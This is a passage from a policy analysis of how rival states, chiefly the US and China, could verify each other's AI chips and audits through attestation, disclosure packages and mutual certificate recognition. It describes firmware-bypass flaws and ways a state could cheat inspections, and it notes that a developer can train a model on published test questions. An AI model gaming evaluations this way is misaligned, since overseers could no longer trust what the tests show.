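1. Requirements, which A publishes. They state that the chip's owner counts as an attacker with a good laboratory and a year to work. The chip must measure all its firmware, refuse older versions, and erase its keys if someone opens the case. A gives a reason for each choice.

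2. Interfaces, also public. A specifies a minimum version of SPDM, the certificate format and the measurements every chip must report. B's engineers write their own verifier and never have to run A's software.

3. Tests. Anyone can run the scripts that check how a chip responds to old firmware or bad requests. A publishes the types of physical attack its laboratories tried and the hours they spent, but only reviewers see the settings that came closest to working.

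4. Reference values. A signs and publishes the hash of each approved firmware release, with a short-form report for the same hash.

5. Implementation. A publishes the code and circuit design of the root of trust. Reviewers from both states read the rest of the security firmware in a guarded room, on A's computers. They also compile it themselves and compare the hash with the published one, because A could otherwise show them clean code and ship something else. A has to make sure that the same code always compiles to exactly the same file. It withholds the design of the chip's arithmetic units, which is commercially valuable and isn't needed to check a signature. A back door could still hide there, so B would want sample chips to examine.

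6. Keys. B gets the maker's public key and a certificate for every declared chip. Reviewers can watch how the factory creates the device secrets, but nobody sees the secrets or the maker's private key.

7. Known flaws. A writes a description *f* of each unfixed flaw, adds random padding *s*, and gives B two hashes, *H*<sub>1</sub>(*f* ‖ *s*) and *H*<sub>2</sub>(*f* ‖ *s*), using one formula from each country. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines American and Russian hash formulas for a similar purpose. A reveals *f* and *s* once it has fixed the flaw, or by an agreed deadline. B can then confirm that A hasn't rewritten the description, though it can't prove that A listed every flaw it knew about.

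A flaw reported in August 2026 shows how a chip with such a package could still mislead B. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) described a way to alter firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before it ran. The chip would still report the hash of the clean version, so B's verifier would accept it. An attacker first had to control another part of the chip's firmware, which would be realistic if A's government and the chip's maker worked together. The flaw affected a newer version of Caliptra than the one NCC Group had reviewed in 2023, and it was in code that makers can't rewrite in finished chips.

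If A discovered such a flaw, it would owe B a warning. But A's own companies might be running the same chips, and the details would help B attack them. A could instead tell B to stop relying on reports from certain versions after a certain date, without explaining why. B would then use inspections or equipment outside the chip until A had a fix. B's hackers could still learn from the notice where to look, so A might be tempted to delay it. An agreement should therefore set a deadline for the notice and a penalty for missing it.

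### How the package could fail

Critics could object that summaries hide weaknesses, as one did in the Caliptra review. NCC Group announced that Caliptra's developers had promptly addressed all 26 findings, and the report's opening summary says they had correctly fixed every one. However, the table of findings lists one minor issue as an accepted risk. The mistake was harmless, but B could notice it only because the full report was public.

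*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), by specialists who test security systems for weaknesses, warns about measures that look secure but do little to stop a determined opponent. These specialists often find such measures, including in nuclear safeguards, and worry most about the ones nobody recognizes. A signed report with a long hash could easily give B false confidence. States should therefore require more than S.A.F.E. does. Each public summary should give the hours spent, the parts the reviewers didn't examine, and the number of flaws they found, including fixed ones. It should also note whether the maker is withholding anything. B would still be safer if its own reviewer read the full report.

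That reviewer could leak what they see. S.A.F.E. can withdraw its approval from a careless company, which is a serious threat to a business but not to an intelligence agency. A should assume that B's government will learn anything B's reviewers remember. The guarded room makes it hard to copy a million lines of code, but a reviewer can easily remember one flaw. Worse, a reviewer who found a flaw might tell B's hackers about it and leave it out of the report.

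A can limit the damage from a leak by having its own experts review the same code first and by keeping the confidential part small. A leak about the root of trust would do A very little harm, because its design is already public. Leaks are a much stronger objection for unpublished firmware and the results of physical attacks. If A couldn't tolerate a leak of some detail, it should keep that detail out of the package and accept that B will trust the chip less.

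Shared tests could also help A cheat. This isn't much of a problem for simple functions. For example, a chip that rejects old firmware every time meets the requirement, even if its designers studied the test. But if A knows which chips B will open, it can prepare those chips for inspection, and if it knows which attacks B will try, it can defend against only those attacks.

B can publish the method and keep its choices secret until the last moment, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers. In the warhead check, the two sides agree on a set of possible measurements, and the inspectors then choose which ones to make. A and B could similarly agree on 50 kinds of attack, and B could pick five at random on the day and try them on chips it had chosen from A's racks that morning. Tests of AI models are harder to share because a developer can train a model on published questions. B would have to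 keep the questions secret until the test and use new ones each time.

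## Whether governments would accept one another's certificates

Government B could test a sample of chips from government A's racks once, but it can't send a team for every new chip and firmware release, so it would eventually have to decide whether to accept a certificate from A's own laboratories. Allies already accept one another's certificates for ordinary security products. Rivals have occasionally shared safety technology, with mixed results.

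### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops the people guarding the weapon from arming it without a code from their leaders. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described American safeguards at a public conference, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them, since Americans were also safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a missile.

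However, the United States did not share PALs with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. In a 2007 New York Times article, Sanger and Broad reported that American officials believed the law prevented them from sharing the system with Pakistan. Pakistani officials suspected that American parts might contain a secret kill switch, and China later had a similar fear about the H20.

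In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states can share simple safety technologies from a distance, but that complex ones need close contact between experts. Early permissive action links (PALs), which guard nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, were little more than combination locks, so engineers who heard about the idea could build their own. Later PALs were electronic and sat deep inside the weapon. Engineers learn to fit such a device partly by working beside people who have done it, and they are unlikely to do that with strangers from a rival's laboratory.

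American and Soviet specialists already had a history of contact. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a regular exchange only in 1994, and it ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese nuclear spying. A similar American program with Russia lasted until 2005. Politics could explain each of these few cases, so they are weak evidence about technology in general. But Ding's distinction fits chip standards well. B's engineers can build a verifier from published message formats without meeting A's engineers, but learning from documents how to judge whether an enclosure can withstand a skilled attacker would be much harder.

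RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* applies the PAL cases to AI. Like Bucknall and colleagues, RAND worries that safety work can also advance capabilities, since a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to carry them out. RAND therefore considers procedures safer to share than technology, and suggests discussing risk-management frameworks, danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

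RAND considers the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. That is a good reason to be careful about sharing research on models, but a weaker reason to withhold a chip standard, because attestation doesn't make a model more capable. The main danger of sharing a chip standard is exposing weak points in the hardware. Procedures also give B little to verify, since an agreed incident form is useful only if A fills it in honestly.

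### How 36 countries accept each other's security certificates

The largest working system for sharing product security certificates is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The Common Criteria are rules for testing the security of IT products, which ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC 15408. For a French firewall, the process works roughly like this:

1. The maker writes down what the product protects and against which threats. It may follow a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for products of that type.
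2. A licensed laboratory examines the product and its documents, and tries to break in.
3. France's certification body supervises the evaluation, then issues a certificate.
4. Japan, as another member, treats that certificate much as if its own certification body had issued it.

The website of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, and 18 more that only accept them. China and Russia are on neither list.

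Hostility between two governments does not by itself keep either out of the Common Criteria arrangement. India issues certificates and Pakistan has agreed to accept them, although the two have fought several wars. Cyprus became an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, even though Turkey, which issues certificates, does not recognise the Cypriot government. But these governments give up little by joining, because the certificates mostly concern commercial products that nobody has to buy.

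Members supervise one another as well as their laboratories. A laboratory normally needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and its national certification body monitors its work. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from countries that already issue them watch it handle trial evaluations. Other members then reassess its certification body about every five years. Two rival countries could copy this peer review fairly easily, since it reveals how a laboratory works without requiring either to hand over a chip design.

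The arrangement covers only modest levels of assurance. The Common Criteria's Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognise certificates up to EAL4 if the product follows a protection profile developed by an international technical community. Without such a profile, they recognise only EAL1 and EAL2, plus the maker's process for fixing flaws. If France certified a firewall at EAL4 without such a profile, Japan would treat the certificate as EAL2.

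These limits date from 2014. The previous arrangement, from 2000, recognised certificates up to EAL4 without a shared profile. Members wanted results that were easier to compare, and a profile with stated tests leaves laboratories less room to differ. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that it prints a note on each certificate to show how far the arrangement covers it.

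EAL2 is far weaker than what B would need. Evaluators score an attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. Suppose one expert (6 points) could extract a chip's signing key in a week (1 point) with specialised equipment (4 points). The attack scores 11, because owning the chip and using only public information add no points. In the general version of the method, an EAL2 product has to resist only attacks that score below 10, so this chip could still be certified. It would fail at EAL4, where the threshold is 14.

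The strictest grade of attack testing has a threshold of 25 points. An attack would score 34 if a state laboratory needed more than six months (19 points), several kinds of expert (8) and custom-built equipment (7) to carry it out. A chip that only such a laboratory could break into would therefore pass at the strictest grade.

At higher levels, the result depends more on the evaluator's skill and on confidential design documents, so a foreign government has to take more on trust. Members, even close allies, may also refuse a certificate and do their own checks when the product will protect classified information.

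### Europe goes further, and China stays outside

CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* describes both the CCRA and SOG-IS, a separate arrangement under which some European countries accept each other's certificates at higher levels. They accept the highest levels for smart cards and for hardware in protective boxes, such as payment terminals. Laboratories in these fields meet regularly and share attack methods that they don't publish. Ding considers this kind of contact between experts necessary for complex technology, and it took years to develop among friendly countries.

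The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with a single scheme, the EUCC, which began operating in February 2025. *One year of EUCC*, by atsec, a company that issues EUCC certificates, reports that the national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and every EU country must accept its certificates. EU countries share a market and a court, yet they took more than four years after the enabling law of 2019 to adopt the scheme.

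China does not belong to the arrangement but uses much the same criteria. Its national standard for evaluating IT security, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024), came into force in November 2024 and is based on ISO/IEC 15408. The Chinese and international texts may diverge as each side revises its own. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), for instance, is a new edition of the part of ISO/IEC 15408 that contains ready-made packages of requirements.

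Foreign makers also need Chinese approval to sell certain products in China. The US government's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that some IT products need China's own safety and quality mark, which can take several months to get. It adds that Chinese regulations can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice by referring to it.

Chinese companies can still get certificates from CCRA members. In 2020 Spain's certification body certified a Huawei 5G base station at an enhanced version of EAL4. Later that year Sweden, also a member, excluded Huawei from its new 5G networks on security grounds. Sweden was worried about the Chinese government's influence over the company, which the equipment's certificate did not address.

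Britain tried a closer form of inspection. From 2010, British-vetted staff examined Huawei's source code at a centre the company paid for, and British intelligence helped oversee their work. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could provide only limited assurance, partly because reviewers had trouble confirming that the code they read matched the code in Britain's networks. In 2020 the government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US sanctions had made the company's chip supply less predictable.

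The Huawei cases are fairly strong evidence that certificates don't settle disputes between rivals. The comparison is imperfect because Britain and Sweden could buy from other suppliers, whereas a state that wants a rival to limit its AI training has to deal with that rival.

### Fitting AI chips and audits into this model

An AI chip is closer than an AI audit to the products that governments already certify:

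| What mutual recognition needs | AI chip | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared criteria | Standards exist for boot, identity and attestation. States would have to add a profile that treats the owner as an attacker. | Nobody has a detailed set that everyone accepts. |
| Something that stays the same | The circuits do. The certificate has to name the firmware's hash and lapse when the firmware changes. | Models and safety settings can change within days. |
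| Comparable testers | Smart-card laboratories have many of the skills, but an AI accelerator is much larger and hotter. | A few organisations do this work, mostly in Western countries. |
| A supervisor | National certification bodies could extend their work. | No country yet licenses frontier AI auditors on another country's behalf. |

Writing the profile for a chip would be a good first project, since technical communities already write profiles partly in public. The disk encryption community, for example, posts proposed changes on GitHub for comment. A root of trust with an open design, such as Caliptra, would suit this process better than a whole GPU. The enclosure might eventually fit Europe's category of hardware in protective boxes.

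Changing who does the testing would be harder. Under the CCRA, A's laboratory can test A's product and A's government can issue the certificate, because the other members trust both. A rival would want its own laboratory involved. B could accept A's results for tests that B can easily repeat, such as whether a chip rejects old firmware, and rerun a random sample of them. For resistance to physical attacks, each chip might need a certificate from both countries. This would duplicate work and give up mutual recognition, but a shared profile would at least let the two laboratories compare results.

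States could start by agreeing on the training and independence an AI auditor needs, using ISO/IEC 42006 or a stricter standard, and by watching one another's auditors at work. They could then accept narrow findings, such as the number of unapproved transfers in a sample, more easily than a verdict that a developer is "safe", because that verdict depends on judgments the governments may not share.

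### What governments did in late 2026

The September agreement between Trump and Xi included the incident channel and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

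Treasury Secretary Bessent went somewhat further on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com. This includes the kind of technical exchange RAND had warned about, and is the closest the two governments have publicly come to common tests. Still, either government could learn how the other tests its models without accepting the results.

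Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain wants to raise international AI standards at the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), so the two allies may soon disagree there.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters, but exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases. A published attestation standard would presumably be exempt, but a company might need permission to show foreign reviewers unpublished software for managing a Chinese cluster.

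American export controls have caused similar trouble. After Washington restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies stopped participating fully in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they feared that technical discussion might count as an export. The Commerce Department exempted standards work in June 2020. The two governments would probably need to write similar exemptions for verification before their engineers could talk freely.

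Other governments have been quicker to make written commitments. The Paris Call of 9 November commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and results published in a standard format. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan. An earlier Canadian list had six, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which adds that the declaration remains open to new signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

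The declaration leaves room for mutual recognition. Signatories promise compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a government could recognise another country's standard but is not obliged to. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", which lets them decide how much outsiders see.

The declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes that began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, which laboratories need to know before they can rely on one another's results. This makes the network the most natural place for allies to start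 recognizing one another's AI tests.

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China would be included in such a process, unlike in the institutes' network. But the American position makes a detailed agreement by November 2027 unlikely.

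### Separate standards or partial recognition

Recent history gives some reason to expect rivals to build separate systems. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own encryption standard, WAPI. Foreign makers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to get the algorithm. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American pressure, and ISO chose a competing standard in 2006. China has since developed its own family of encryption methods, and a government that distrusts American cryptography after Dual_EC_DRBG has an understandable reason to want them.

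Countries that use different cryptography can still share a protocol, because SPDM includes Chinese signature and hash methods among its options. A Chinese chip could therefore respond to an American verifier in a shared message format while signing with Chinese cryptography. Each side would still have to decide whether to trust the other's algorithms, which are publicly available to study.

Civil aviation shows that trade and shared risk can lead the United States and China to cooperate more closely. In 2017 their regulators agreed on procedures for relying on each other's approvals of aircraft and parts. Both countries had aircraft to sell and passengers to protect. Each still made its own safety decisions. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did.

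The aviation example is encouraging, but it depends on a shared interest that may not exist for AI. No aviation regulator gains when an aircraft crashes, whereas one government could gain a great deal by issuing a false certificate that led another to slow its AI work. Aircraft makers also don't usually try to hide what their products do after certification. Governments are therefore most likely to accept one another's certificates for measures against risks they both want to prevent, such as criminals stealing a model, and least likely to accept them for limits on their most advanced systems.

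The most likely outcome over the next few years is that China and the United States use many of the same technical standards but issue separate certificates. Allies, especially in Europe, will probably recognise each other's results more fully. Rivals might accept a few narrow tests that they can repeat themselves.

Several developments would make complete separation more likely. China could require Chinese cryptography for every attestation report and keep parts of the method secret, or apply its new export controls to verification tools. The United States could allow only American companies to operate the systems that check exported chips. It would also be a bad sign if the Super Intelligence Dialogue kept meeting without technical staff.

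Partial recognition would look more plausible if the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and on a common format for test results. Chinese participation in one of the institutes' joint tests would be stronger evidence, because it would put experts in regular contact before either country needed to rely on the other. It would also matter if China applied to accept CCRA certificates, though existing members, including the United States, decide whom to admit.

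The two countries could also find out cheaply how far their laboratories agree. Each could choose an obsolete security chip, so that no current chip would be at risk, and send samples to both laboratories. One laboratory would test them under the Common Criteria and the other under GB/T 18336, without seeing each other's results. If the reports listed the same flaws and gave them similar attack scores, B would have some reason to accept A's reports on simple functions. If the reports differed, the engineers would know which tests to work on together.
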